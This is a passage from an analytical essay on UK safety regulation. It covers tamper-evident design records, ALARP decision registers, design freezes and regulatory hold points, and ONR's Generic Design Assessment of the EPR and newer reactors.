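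A name and a date are easy to fake. Anyone can type last year's date at the top of a document, and a computer dates files using a clock that its owner can reset. A version history is harder to fake because it has to be consistent with everything else that happened. ONR expects the index of records to show the date of each revision and who approved it. The company should enter records in the index before it distributes or stores them. A document that refers to a supplier's quotation from June but has an index entry from March needs an explanation.

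To prevent unrecorded changes, ONR wants a correction to meet the same standard of approval as the original and to carry a date and the name of the person who made it. The earlier text must remain readable, which means crossing out the wrong words with a single line on paper, or keeping the previous version on a computer. The company should also have a way to prevent and detect fraudulent entries when people create and authenticate records.

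These controls still depend on the company that owns the records. Cryptographic timestamps reduce this dependence. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The company sends the fingerprint to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service never sees the document, so the company reveals no trade secrets.

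The company can also link its records in a chain. Let *H* be the hash function and *R*ₙ the *n*th record, including its date. The fingerprint of each record then depends on the one before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*R*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose the water company has made 50 records and wants to rewrite number 12. This would change *h*₁₂, which would change *h*₁₃, and so on up to *h*₅₀. The company could recalculate all of these in a moment, but if it had sent *h*₅₀ to its regulator the month before, the new *h*₅₀ would not match the regulator's copy. A regulator can therefore protect the whole history from undetected changes by holding one short string, although it would still need to see the records to learn what they contain.

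A 30-year retention period complicates this. In its storage guidance, ONR accepts floppy disks for up to three years, optical discs for five (or longer with periodic checks) and properly stored paper for 30. A company will have to copy its electronic records several times, and ONR expects it to check that each copy is accurate. Converting a file to a new format changes its digital fingerprint even if every word stays the same, so the company must keep the original file beside the readable copy or get an independent person to certify the conversion. It will probably also have to renew old timestamps as the mathematics behind them becomes easier to break. ONR notes that courts accept electronic records as evidence but that the weight given to such records is uncertain, so a company should produce the original document where it has one.

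### What a timestamp cannot prove

A timestamp from 3 March proves that a file existed by then, but not that the decision was still open when the file was written. The project manager might have promised the order to a tank supplier in January and then commissioned a study to support it. The study's date would be accurate, but the study would not be evidence of a free choice. An inspector would have to compare the record with contracts, purchase orders and project schedules from the same months to discover this.

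A timestamp also does not prove that a record is the only one. A company could write and timestamp two records on the same day, one rejecting batch production because of its cost and the other because of the chemicals involved. After an accident, it could produce whichever looked better. Numbering the records in a single chain helps, because an inspector can see that a number is missing and ask for the record. But the regulator has to receive the chain's fingerprints from the start, or the company could keep two chains.

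The most serious limit is that a timestamp cannot show that the recorded reasons were the real ones. The manager who wants the tank because it will arrive sooner can write on the day of the decision that operators might mishandle the chemicals for batch production. He may even half believe it. The record would still pass every test of authorship, date and version history.

A contemporaneous record with a false reason is still much better than none. It shows that somebody proposed batch production, which the consultant in the earlier example never learned. It may also show the estimated cost, which an inspector can check against suppliers' prices from the same year. The manager has to choose his excuse before he knows what will go wrong. If he blames the difficulty of handling chemicals and the company then handles similar chemicals elsewhere on the site, the excuse looks weak, and he can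 no longer replace it with a better one.

### The evidence from one pilot project

Even an ideal record is useless if engineers don't fill it in. Stephens and Round had seen this on several projects, where the safety team arrived near the end, found no record of the decisions that affected safety, and searched unrelated design documents for arguments to fit the finished design. The designers sometimes resisted any suggestion that they had chosen badly. Stephens and Round partly blamed the companies' procedures, which were long, written for safety experts, and easy for other engineers to regard as somebody else's job.

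They tried a simpler procedure on a front-end engineering design (FEED) project run by the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler. FEED is the stage at which engineers settle the main features of a plant before working out the details. Stephens and Round chose this project because it would involve many decisions that affected safety and included formal studies of process options, power generation and layout. The client had procedures of its own but had agreed to let the contractor follow the contractor's less prescriptive ones.

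The project's terms of reference applied the procedure to every design decision in which safety was a significant consideration. Each technical study also received a one-paragraph summary of the approach. Engineers had a checklist for simple decisions and a chart for checking whether the options differed significantly in safety, whether the safest had been chosen, and whether the chosen option met good safety practice. They had to justify choosing any option other than the safest. They could pass complicated decisions to the safety team, which also listened for unreported decisions at weekly meetings and in a workshop on improving value.

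When Stephens and Round reviewed the register at the end, they found that the design disciplines had raised about 70% of the items and the safety team the rest. This is encouraging, since the people who make a decision are the first to know about it. But the engineers generally did not follow the written procedure. They asked the safety team informal questions, or mentioned the issue in a study report that the safety team would review. Presumably the safety team then wrote many of the entries. If so, the register often recorded the engineers' reasons second-hand.

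Only 11% of items needed a detailed assessment, and a short argument was enough for the rest. Companies could reasonably conclude that keeping a register takes little effort. The figure is weaker evidence that the short arguments were good, because people on the same project decided that they were sufficient.

Wherever Stephens and Round could identify an inherently safest option, the project had adopted it. This is the most impressive result, but in many cases they could not tell which option was safest, either because the options used the same kind of protection or because each combined several kinds. A record of the reasoning would matter most in these cases. The result also risks being circular, because it is tempting to describe an option as the safest after choosing it.

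The original studies' recommendations were unchanged after the ALARP assessment in almost every case. Either the engineers had taken safety into account from the start, as the procedure intended, or the assessment tended to confirm whatever they had already recommended. The pilot's results are consistent with both explanations.

Stephens and Round checked the ALARP register for missing entries by comparing it with a register of key decisions that the project's engineering managers had kept independently of the safety team. They found no safety decisions missing from the ALARP register. The check is useful and simple enough for any company to copy, though it could not have revealed a decision that nobody had written down.

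They then compared the pilot with two other oil and gas projects, which Amec Foster Wheeler had not carried out.

| Project | Stage | How the project assessed ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Front-end design | Throughout, with all disciplines asked to take part |
| Onshore comparison | Engineering, procurement and construction | In the traditional way, at the end |
| Offshore comparison | Detailed design | During the project, by the safety team alone |

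In the pilot, the other disciplines raised more of the items. The pilot also used cost-benefit analysis less, had more opportunity to change the design, and adopted inherently safer features. This fits the idea that early records lead to safer designs, but the pilot was also at an earlier stage than either comparison. Stephens and Round acknowledge that front-end design offers chances to build in safety features that would be difficult to add later. The offshore project comes closest to a fair comparison because its team also assessed decisions as it made them, though it differed from the pilot in stage, contractor and type of plant.

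The projects also counted items differently. The pilot put its formal risk assessment in the separate hazard register, so its count left out many items that safety studies would otherwise have contributed. If the design disciplines raised 70 of the 100 items in a register, adding 40 items from safety studies would reduce the disciplines' share from 70% to 50% without any change in how the engineers behaved. Some of the difference between the projects may therefore come from how they counted items, as Stephens and Round point out for the safety-study items.

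Round and Stephens acknowledge that a fully controlled comparison is impossible and that such results can never be definitive. They still conclude that the study "confirmed the value" of the simplified procedure, which is too strong a claim for one hand-picked project assessed by people with a stake in it. Round worked for Amec Foster Wheeler, and both were recommending the procedure to others. The pilot shows that a design team can keep such a register without much trouble. It gives only weak evidence that the register changed any decisions, and it did not test whether the recorded reasons were honest.

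### Disclosure and candour

Lawyers might object that people will not write honestly if a court can later read what they wrote. Pretty Polly's memorandum counted against it in the knitting-factory litigation, and a company that documents every design decision will have many more papers that could be used in the same way.

A 2008 General Motors (GM) training presentation listed nearly 70 words and phrases for staff to avoid in writing. Some, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", would add little to an engineering report, but the list also included "safety", "defect", "dangerous" and "problem". Engineers could write that something "does not perform to design" instead of calling it a defect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle safety regulator, published the presentation along with a consent order that GM signed in May 2014 over its slow recall of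 cars with a faulty ignition switch.

Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate its delayed recall, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A duty to keep records could make matters worse if companies respond by holding the real discussion off the record and writing up a bland version afterwards.

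One reply is that keeping no records is riskier in Britain than the objection assumes. In most American product lawsuits, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on the company instead, and ONR notes that a court would ask the company for evidence. A company that kept no records lacks some of the best evidence it could have offered, though it may still decide that no evidence is better than damaging evidence.

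Regulators can also make a missing record an offence in itself. Condition 6 already does this for records that a nuclear operator needs to demonstrate compliance. An operator that failed to keep minutes of its safety committee would be in breach however safe its plant was. This does less to prevent bland records, because a regulator can punish a company far more easily for leaving a column blank than for filling it in with cautious wording.

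The form of the record may help prevent blandness. GM's presentation also instructed staff to confine themselves to engineering results, facts and judgements, which suits a decision register quite well. An inspector could learn most of what matters from the entry "Batch production: £2 million more, no bulk chlorine on site", though it contains no dramatic language. Including a question about whether the options differ in safety also makes it harder for staff to avoid the word "safety". When the regulator announced the order, its acting head, David Friedman, complained that engineers need terms such as "defect" and "safety related" to warn their superiors clearly. A company that bans those words therefore loses warnings it needs.

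Parliament could go further and prevent courts from using decision records against the people who wrote them. This would probably make the records more candid, but it would also take evidence away from injured people, and a company could try to protect an embarrassing fact by putting it in the register. Limited protection might be easier to defend, such as a rule that a company cannot be penalised merely for listing a safer option but can be penalised for rejecting it without good reason.

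There is little evidence for any of these replies. One small clue is that engineers in the pilot mostly raised safety decisions by asking a colleague rather than completing the form. Stephens and Round do not report that anyone was afraid of lawyers. The engineers may have found it quicker to ask, in which case a shorter form would improve the record more than a change in the law would.

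## Design freezes and hold points

A company can record the reasons for a choice and carry on building without anyone reading the record. By the time someone does, a safety measure that was once compulsory may have become too expensive to require, as happened with batch production at the water-treatment works. Someone must therefore be able to stop work until a review is finished.

### How delay changes the answer

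Suppose a company is designing a reactor with two emergency cooling pumps in the same room, where a single fire could disable both. Separate rooms would prevent harm worth £4 million over the life of the plant. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company may refuse to separate the pumps only if separating them would cost more than £40 million.

At the concept stage, separation means a slightly longer building and more pipe. It costs £10 million, so the company must do it. After the design freeze it costs £60 million, because engineers would have to redo the foundations, the pipe and cable routes, and the calculations that depend on them. The company may now refuse, although a fire is as likely and as harmful as before.

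Let *C*₀ be the cost of the measure while the choice is still open, and *R*(*t*) the extra cost of undoing and repeating work at time *t*. With *B* for the benefit and *D* for the disproportion factor, as before, the company may refuse once

*C*₀ + *R*(*t*) > *D* × *B*

For the pumps, this happens when the rework would cost more than £30 million. If that cost grows by £2 million a month, the company must separate the pumps only if someone raises the problem in the first 15 months. A measure that cost £35 million from the start would stop being compulsory after two and a half months, so the most expensive compulsory measures are the first to lapse. This can happen without bad faith, for example if the company schedules its fire study too late.

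The benefit also shrinks once the plant is running, because fewer years remain in which to prevent an accident. If the £4 million is spread evenly over 40 years, the spending limit falls by £1 million a year. A measure that always costs £25 million would be compulsory when the plant opens but not after 15 years. HSE accepts that a plant's projected lifetime and the danger of installing the measure in an existing plant can both affect what is reasonably practicable. ONR is stricter about arguments based on remaining life, but may accept them if the closing date is irrevocably fixed and typically no more than ten years away. With 25 years left, the company would probably still have to fit the measure.

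### Costs of the company's own making

The company's decision to freeze the design with both pumps in one room accounts for £50 million of the £60 million cost. It is not obvious that the company should be able to count that £50 million against the measure.

HSE's principles for judging ALARP say that an existing plant may carry more risk than a similar new one, partly because fitting a measure later costs more than designing it in. ONR's ALARP guide lets the dutyholder count any costs it bears in implementing the measure, including lost profit. Neither of these documents nor HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* has a rule against counting costs created by the dutyholder's own earlier choice, so on the face of it the company can count the full £60 million.

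Other rules may lower the figure. HSE allows only costs that are necessary and sufficient for the measure, which excludes "gold plating". Suppose the £60 million includes £15 million for better pumps that the company wanted anyway, and £8 million for a delay that a late turbine would have caused regardless. Without these, the cost is £37 million, and at that cost the company must separate the pumps.

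The checklist also makes it hard to defend refusing a measure whose cost is only slightly over the limit. HSE points out that some estimates may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has used the extreme value, it does not have a compelling case for refusal if the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin. The pumps would cost 15 times their benefit, which is only 1.5 times the permitted factor of 10. If the estimates are uncertain by a factor of three, the cost would have to exceed 30 times the benefit, or £120 million, before a refusal looked convincing.

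Both regulators also forbid companies to use cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice, unless the alternative is at least as effective. This rule would probably be enough to decide the pump case, because nuclear engineers routinely separate backup equipment. It would help much less with an unfamiliar hazard that has no established practice.

HSE's starting point for plant under construction could also help, because HSE compares options with one already known to be reasonably practicable. An inspector could start from separate rooms and treat the shared room as a cheaper, less safe departure. The company would reply that moving the pumps now really does cost £60 million, and HSE's guidance does not resolve this disagreement.

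There is a decent argument for letting the company count all the costs. It would have to spend the money whatever the reason, and £60 million might prevent far more than £4 million of harm if spent elsewhere. Even careful engineers discover some problems late. But a company that can always count its own rework has a reason to put off awkward questions. One compromise would be to use what the measure would have cost when the company should first have considered it. An inspector would then need a dated estimate for the rejected option, which the company may not have kept.

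### The stages of a design

ONR's guide to design safety sets out a typical sequence of stages. The table below lists ONR's stages and reports, and the last column applies them to the invented reactor.

| Stage | Safety report due | What the company might settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inception and initial brief | None listed | That the reactor must stay cool during a fire |
| Feasibility studies and optioneering | None listed | Whether to use pumps or a system driven by gravity |
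| Conceptual design | Preliminary safety report | How many pumps to have, and in how many rooms |
| Scheme design, ending in a design freeze | None listed | The size and position of each room |
| Detailed design, ending in another freeze | Pre-construction safety report | Pipe routes, cable routes and doors |

In the last row, the freeze comes before the pre-construction safety report. ONR acknowledges that time and money make changes difficult by then, and concludes that regulators need to take an interest earlier. The order may do no harm if the people writing the report have worked alongside the designers throughout, as ONR wants. If they arrive at the end, they have a finished design to defend, like the consultant at the water-treatment works.

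The earlier report may not help much, because it predates most of the evidence. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, describes the safety case in the early design stages as mostly a statement of intent, claims and principles. The company could promise that no single fire will disable the cooling system, but not yet show how. It might put both pumps in one room and assume that a fire barrier between them will work. If the barrier fails its tests two years later, separate rooms may already be too expensive. ONR therefore wants key research results early in the design, and wants the safety case to record any assumption that affects later stages.

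ONR also says that the company should have an adequate safety case for each stage of the project before that stage begins. Before construction, for example, there must be confidence that the layout does not rule out safe operation. This check should catch mistakes such as a shared pump room.

Freezes are still useful. Structural engineers cannot finish the foundations if the room layout keeps changing, and reviewers need a settled design. A project without freezes would probably be less safe, because teams would be working from different drawings.

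### Changes after a freeze

A freeze should not rule out all further changes, according to ONR. The company has to justify each one formally and assess its implications, in as much depth as its importance for safety deserves. ONR's general principles of change control amount to five steps:

1. Recognise the change.
2. Understand how it affects safety.
3. Agree it at the right level of authority.
4. Control how people carry it out and hear about it.
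5. Update the documents.

As the design matures, senior managers normally take over the third step. They can see the consequences for the whole project, but they usually also answer for its schedule and budget. ONR warns that resisting changes because they seem difficult will damage safety, since people will then fail to recognise changes the plant needs.

Change control also shifts the burden of justification onto whoever wants a safer option. In safest-first selection, anyone who wants a less safe option has to justify it. After a freeze, the engineer who wants separate pump rooms has to justify them, while nobody has to justify leaving the pumps together. A company could partly correct this by recording its reasons for accepting or rejecting every proposed safety change.

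The combined effect of small changes can go unnoticed. One hole drilled through a fire barrier for a cable may do no harm, but 30 could make the barrier useless. ONR expects companies to check that small deviations have not gradually defeated the purpose of the design, and to consider defects in equipment and materials together as well as singly. Builders also need a way to send questions back to the designers. ONR recommends giving this job to site engineers who have worked in a design office, presumably because they are more likely to know which changes matter.

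### Who can stop the work

Large projects usually have internal gates, where managers decide whether to approve and fund the next stage. ONR notes that a gate may require particular design and safety documents. A gate can be demanding, but the company sets it and can waive it. A gate can also interrupt the design team's work, and the engineers who understand the early choices may have moved to another project by the time work resumes.

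A company can ignore a regulator's advice, at least for the time being, but it commits an offence if it continues past a legally binding hold point without the regulator's consent.

The term "hold point" can refer to a legally binding stop or one that a company sets for itself. NNB GenCo, the company building the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, had its own procedure called "Define, Manage and Release Key Hold Points". ONR examined the procedure before licensing the site and, on what it called limited evidence, accepted it as adequate for licensing. A company can release a hold point under its own procedure without asking ONR, unless ONR has also required consent.

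ONR gets this power from the nuclear site licence. Condition 19 covers the construction or installation of new plant that may affect safety. The company must have adequate arrangements for controlling the work and, where appropriate, divide it into stages. ONR can require the company to obtain its consent before starting construction or moving between any stages ONR chooses.

Condition 20 gives ONR similar control over design changes during construction. Without it, the company could get consent to build two pump rooms and then build one. Condition 21 covers commissioning and lets ONR require consent before a plant starts operating.

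At Hinkley Point C, ONR set a series of hold points that the company could pass only after intensive assessment and inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK ONR grants permission for next construction phase at Hinkley Point C*. One came at the end of November 2021, before workers began installing mechanical and electrical equipment in bulk. The company did not need a new licence, but the article reports that it had to present evidence to ONR first. ONR looked at design and safety and four other themes, including fire safety and the capability of the organisation.

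Construction had started five years earlier. A hold point at that stage can prevent a company from installing equipment before it is ready to do so safely, but it comes too late to choose again between basic layouts. Even the earliest consent under Condition 19 may come after the detailed design has been frozen. ONR can still refuse consent, and a refusal before anyone pours concrete costs much less than one afterwards. But these conditions bind only companies that already have a site licence, which is one reason regulators also review reactor designs earlier, through Generic Design Assessment.

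### Weaker powers outside the nuclear industry

HSE often has less power over a design than ONR has over construction. Under section 6 of the 1974 Act, inspectors can intervene in the design of "any article for use at work", such as a machine, but a whole installation may not count as one. In guidance dating from 2003, HSE tells its inspectors that if no other legislation applies, they may have "no formal powers to halt the design" even if they have serious concerns. They should instead try to persuade the company by pointing out that it may face enforcement when the plant comes into use.

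Delay weakens this threat. If an inspector warns the company about a £10 million measure and the company builds without it, the company can later argue that adding it would cost £60 million. A written warning is still worth giving, because the company could not then claim that nobody had thought of the measure.

HSE is in a stronger position where the law requires the company to submit a safety case or plan at the design stage. In some cases, HSE can then stop the work as well as reject the document.

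Offshore oil and gas companies had an intermediate arrangement under safety case regulations made in 2005, which new regulations largely replaced in 2015. Matiti explains in *Inherent Safety application to ensure an ALARP design at Concept Stage* that the company had to send HSE a design notification before submitting its safety case. The notification had to describe how the design had developed from the initial concept, the philosophy behind it, and how the preferred option reduced risks to ALARP. The company could not finalise the design until it had received and addressed HSE's comments.

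The notification made the company explain its choice while it could still change it. But a company might address a comment by explaining why it disagreed, so the notification was weaker than a requirement for consent. HSE had firmer control later, because an installation could not operate in British waters without an approved safety case.

### When a regulator should step in

HSE suggests that inspectors consider intervening at five points:

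- during early discussions about a possible development
- once the company has reviewed and ranked the main concepts
- once it has considered alternatives within the detailed design
- while it is considering further safety measures for the completed design
- during construction and commissioning, to check that the work is not undermining the design philosophy.

Before a company selects a concept for a major hazard site, HSE's intervention is generally advisory. HSE bases its intervention on industry-specific legislation only at the detailed design stage. Inspectors therefore have the least power early in the design, when the company is freest to follow their suggestions.

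Early hold points come when the project team has the least information. Matiti describes a team deciding whether to put a test separator, a vessel used in testing the output of oil wells, on a wellhead platform or on a floating production vessel moored nearby. The floating vessel would need another high-pressure pipeline from the platform and more pumps that might leak. The platform would avoid this and cost less, but the separator would need an electric heater and a large power cable there, and the added weight might prevent a crane from installing the top of the platform in a single lift. The team favoured the platform on most of its safety criteria, but had not yet worked out the effect on installation. An inspector who demanded a firm answer about the lift would have had to wait for the next phase of the design, when the choice would have been harder to reverse.

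ONR asks its inspectors to weigh the influence they gain by giving guidance early against the disruption they can cause by questioning immature concepts in detail. Inspectors could, for instance, ask the reactor company why both pumps are in one room without demanding a full fire analysis of a room that has not yet been designed.

Early involvement can also look like approval. Suppose an inspector discusses the fire risk in the pump room, and the company later claims that the regulator accepted the whole layout, including the risk of flooding. HSE tells inspectors to explain how far they are intervening so that companies do not assume they have "blanket approval". The inspector should therefore state in writing that the discussion covered only fire. Even then, an inspector who has recommended a layout may be reluctant to criticise it later. ONR allows its inspectors to offer guidance but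 requires them to reach independent judgements.

### What makes a hold point bind

A hold point needs a stated question that can be answered yes or no, such as "Has the company shown that separate pump rooms are not reasonably practicable?" The answer determines what the company may build. A broader question, such as "Is the project ready to proceed?", tends to lead to a discussion of budgets and staffing.

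The reviewer must receive the evidence early enough before the meeting to ask for more. It should include the list of options and the dated cost estimates, as well as the argument for the chosen design. If the company can pass the hold point by promising to finish its fire study later, it may finish the study after rework has become too expensive. Some work can safely wait, such as choosing the colour of warning signs, but the company should not be able to postpone anything that might change the decision.

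A hold point also needs someone who can refuse permission to proceed. A project manager whose bonus depends on the schedule is a poor choice, even if the procedure gives him the authority. A regulator with a legal power of consent is much better placed, but may still find that power hard to use. At Hinkley Point C, refusing consent for the new phase would have delayed the expansion of the workforce to 4,000. ONR protects itself from some of this pressure by treating certain national concerns, such as "keeping the lights on", as outside its authority.

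Finally, the alternative must still be available. The reactor company should hold its review well before the 15 months are up, and before it signs any contract that assumes a shared pump room. It may also have to spend money to keep the choice open. Reserving enough ground for the longer building might cost £1 million, which the company would lose if the reviewers approved the shared room. If they rejected it, the company could separate the pumps for close to the original £10 million.

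## What Generic Design Assessment has asked for and found

Reactor vendors usually bring a design to Britain after years of work on it. Generic Design Assessment (GDA) lets the UK regulators review the design before or alongside an application to build it at a particular site, so they can ask for changes before construction starts. ONR examines safety and security, and the Environment Agency examines environmental protection. The regulators created GDA in 2007 after the government asked them how to reduce the risks of new reactor projects (Atkin, 2025, *World first as GE Vernova completes Step 2 Generic Design Assessment*).

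The requesting party is the organisation that submits the design, usually the vendor. It pays ONR's costs, and ONR warns in its *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) that the party's own costs will be significantly higher. GDA is voluntary, and passing it does not give permission to build, but ONR expects most vendors to take part because a future operator will want early warning of any serious objection.

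### The three steps

| Step | Indicative length | What ONR does | What the requesting party provides on ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | 12 months | Agrees the scope and learns about the design | The process it will use to show that risks are ALARP |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | 12 months | Looks for "showstoppers" that could rule the design out | A demonstration that the design is likely to reduce risks to ALARP |
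| 3. Detailed assessment | 24 months | Examines samples of the safety case in depth | The detailed evidence behind its earlier claims |

The steps work a little like hold points. Before each new step, the requesting party reviews its own readiness, and ONR then decides whether the assessment should continue. ONR can halt the assessment but cannot stop the requesting party from continuing the design or building the same reactor abroad.

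A design that passes all three steps receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC). This means ONR is confident that a company could build and operate the reactor safely and securely on a suitable site. If significant but solvable problems remain, ONR may issue an interim DAC that lists them. ONR leaves other questions, such as those that depend on the site, to the future operator.

A full assessment covers 22 topics, from chemistry to human factors. ONR can only sample the documents in each, so it may never examine the reasons for a particular design choice.

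During Step 2, ONR and the requesting party agree a design reference point, the date at which the company freezes the design reference, a list of all the documents that define its reactor. The safety case must describe the reactor exactly as those documents define it. If the company later wants to change the design, for example by moving a pump, it has to grade the change by its possible effect on safety and security, and tell ONR if the change is significant. It also keeps a master list of the documents it has submitted, revised or withdrawn.

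An inspector can therefore work out what the design was on a given date and what changed afterwards. But this history starts only at the reference point, and the documents in it define the chosen design and need not mention the alternatives.

ONR wants to meet the designers while it can influence them most, but it will not assess a design so immature that inspectors might end up helping to design it. It also expects the company to have done adequate research before the assessment starts. Many of the most important choices will therefore be several years old when ONR first sees them.

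### Two rules about options

ONR's technical guidance on GDA, *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets one rule for options that a company considers during the process and another for choices it made earlier.

For new and continuing design work, the company needs a procedure that requires its engineers to consider several options, identify the reasonably practicable option or set of options with the greatest safety benefit, and show their reasoning. Following the nine-step optioneering process would satisfy this rule.

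ONR asks for less on choices made before GDA. It expects the company to have already made its fundamental decisions, perhaps without considering ALARP explicitly, and doesn't ask the company to repeat that work. The company should be ready to provide "a narrative and justification" that explains how it made significant choices, which factors it considered, and why the result is consistent with ALARP.

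Such a narrative is a retrospective justification, and ONR has a good practical reason for requesting one. Foreign designers could not have been expected to follow a British legal test, and if ONR refused late explanations, it could only reject their designs or make them start again. But the rule does not require the company to support its narrative with documents from the time of the decision.

Other requirements make up for some of this. A company must keep looking for improvements even after its design meets ONR's numerical risk targets. If it finds that it could reasonably do more, it must start the necessary analysis or design change without waiting for ONR to tell it to. ONR also expects the owner of an older design to take account of newer standards, research and operating experience. These checks can expose a poor design even if the company gives a misleading account of the design's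 origins. They are less likely to uncover a good alternative that the company has left out.

### The EPR's account of its own history

The EPR is a large pressurised water reactor developed in France and Germany between 1987 and 2006. The French electricity producer EDF and the French reactor builder AREVA submitted a British version to the first round of GDA, which began in 2007. The design passed in 2012 and is now under construction at Hinkley Point C. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report, has a chapter on the optioneering behind the design. Its first version dates from April 2008, 21 years after development began.

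The designers evaluated and rejected some 20 passive safety features, and EDF and AREVA describe ten of them. Passive features rely mainly on natural forces such as gravity, although many need a valve to open first. One of the ten was the safety condenser, which would have removed heat from the reactor after shutdown.

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core passes through steam generators and boils a separate supply of water. The safety condenser would have stood outside the containment building, connected to a steam generator. In an emergency, its valves would open. Steam would condense inside its tubes and flow back to the steam generator as water. Water from a higher pool would boil on the outside of the tubes and carry the heat into the atmosphere. The valves needed so little power that batteries could run them for several hours if the electrical generators failed.

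The designers judged passive features by simplicity of design, simplicity of operation, safety and cost. The condenser had a safety advantage because it could reduce the release of radioactivity if a steam generator tube burst. According to EDF and AREVA, the designers rejected it because it did not meet all the criteria, and in particular was not simple or cost-effective.

EDF and AREVA say little more about the decision. They do not put a figure on the condenser's cost or benefit, say when the designers rejected it, or cite a document from the time. Their only reference for the discussion of passive features is the January 2009 issue of a British guide to ALARP. They write that the designers required proven technology "in accordance with the HSE Guidance". But the design work ended in 2006 and, they acknowledge, did not formally apply ALARP, so British guidance can hardly have been the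 designers' original reason.

The explanation is therefore a later account, though it probably draws on real studies. EDF and AREVA give details of other rejected features that look like engineering results, such as a cooler that would have needed at least 1,000 square metres of surface and a height difference of at least 20 metres. They also acknowledge that several rejected features had advantages, which someone writing only to persuade might have left out. They say the designers documented their decisions and reasons. If those documents survive, EDF and AREVA could have cited them. Without them, a reader can't tell how far the condenser's cost would have exceeded its safety benefit.

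EDF and AREVA conclude that the process was "closely analogous" to ALARP, but their own criteria make this doubtful. The criteria required a passive system to offer clear economic advantages as well as safety advantages, whereas the gross disproportion test does not require a safety measure to have any economic advantage. The designers' risk models also could not have fully measured the safety benefit, because before 2006 they covered only core damage and releases of radioactivity. The companies extended them to the consequences for people off the site only for the British version.

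The order of the decisions also mattered, because a team that compares options only after fixing the plant's size may be starting too late. EDF and AREVA say the process began with the size of the plant, and the designers preferred a large one because of operating experience and lower costs. The designers later ruled out two passive features because the reactor was too powerful for them. One would have flooded the space around the reactor vessel to keep a melted core inside the vessel. The other would have cooled a metal containment building from the outside. Both rejections may be right for a reactor of this size, but EDF and AREVA do not say whether anyone compared the large plant with a smaller one that could have used these features.

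The designers did revise other decisions. After tests on a large model, they replaced a partial composite lining inside the containment building with a steel one. They also enlarged the building from 75,000 to 80,000 cubic metres after further studies of how to limit hydrogen concentration in an accident. So optioneering did take place, although the surviving explanation is not detailed enough to justify each result.

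### How the EPR changed for Britain

In January 2024, Hinkley Point C's builder, NNB GenCo, announced higher costs and a longer schedule. It said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR asked the company which changes had affected cost and schedule most, and discussed seven groups of them in *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (2024).

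| Group | Main changes | ONR's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High integrity components | More tests and analysis, and a short straight pipe in the main cooling circuit | Nobody could mitigate the failure of parts such as the reactor vessel, and the pipe leaves fewer welds that are hard to inspect |
| Categorisation and classification | Higher standards for some equipment, such as the cooling of used fuel | The original method ranked some systems too low |
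| Control and instrumentation | A hardwired backup that uses no software | One software error might have disabled both computer-based systems |
| Heating, ventilation and air conditioning | Backup ventilation, and an extra floor on two buildings | Safety equipment might not work if ventilation failed |
| Insulation | Reflective metal in place of most fibrous material | Loose fibres could block the flow of cooling water |
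| Concrete and steel | Larger buildings and some new ones | Site conditions and the company's own improvements probably caused much of the increase |
| Smaller changes | Extra barriers against leaks from the fuel pool, and monitors on fire doors | The original safety case did not deal adequately with leaks or with doors left open |

ONR disputes that it caused most of the 7,000 changes. EDF and AREVA proposed 82 changes during GDA. About 5,000 of the others seem to date from a design phase between 2014 and 2018, for which no breakdown is available. In the next phase, only 7% of the changes had a significant impact, and some of those concerned cost or schedule rather than safety. ONR estimates that the building changes it agreed during GDA added less than 5% to the concrete and steel in the main civil works.

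ONR was reviewing its own conduct, so its conclusion that the changes were proportionate needs some caution. However, it let NNB GenCo choose which changes to discuss. It also accepts that the changes took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated, and that it could not compare Hinkley Point C like for like with the French reference plant.

The EPR's control systems show how the stage of a project affects the remedy. The original design relied on two computer-based systems whose technologies came from the same company, so both might have contained the same error. The British, Finnish and French regulators objected. Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish EPR, already had a hardwired backup, which ONR took as a sign that fitting one would not be disproportionate. EDF and AREVA added one to the British design. Flamanville 3, the French plant, was further advanced when the regulators issued their joint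 statement, so its designers instead duplicated some safety functions between the two existing systems.

In the insulation case, EDF and AREVA had studied their chosen option thoroughly without justifying the choice. They wanted to wrap the main reactor components in fibrous material, but after a pipe break, loose fibres could clog the filters that protected the cooling system. The companies told ONR that they had done substantial development and testing and expected to resolve the problem. According to ONR, this work did not show why their option reduced risks so far as was reasonably practicable. Sizewell B, an older British reactor, already made extensive use of metal foil insulation, so even a successful filter test would not have shown why the EPR needed fibre.

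NNB GenCo later decided to replace nearly all the fibre with metal insulation, but it did not submit the formal change until 2020, about seven years after GDA. The metal took up more space, and the company had to alter the filters and retest the pumps. It described the consequences as a multi-year recovery project. Comparing fibre directly with metal during GDA might have prevented much of this extra work.

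ONR concludes that it identified the changes early and that they have stayed largely the same since 2012. This is fair for the backup control system, but less so for the insulation or the ventilation, for which NNB GenCo set up a task force in 2015. ONR raised both problems early, and the company settled on solutions years later.

### Designs that arrive unfinished

The EPR was a mature design when it entered GDA, but some newer designs are not. In 2019, the two regulators introduced an option to stop or pause the assessment after two steps, partly for small modular reactors (SMRs), which are less powerful than conventional ones, and partly for designs that need more development.

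| Design | Dates of GDA | Extent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | 2007 to 2012 | Full assessment | DAC |
| UK HPR1000 | 2017 to 2022 | Full assessment | DAC |
| BWRX-300 | Just under two years, to December 2025 | Two steps | GDA statement |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | April 2022 to December 2026 (expected) | Three steps | DAC sought |

A company that stops after Step 2 receives a GDA statement, in which ONR says how confident it is in the design so far and where it will need to look more closely. The assessors finished the first two steps for the BWRX-300, GE Vernova's small reactor, in just under two years. Atkin says a full assessment could take up to five years.

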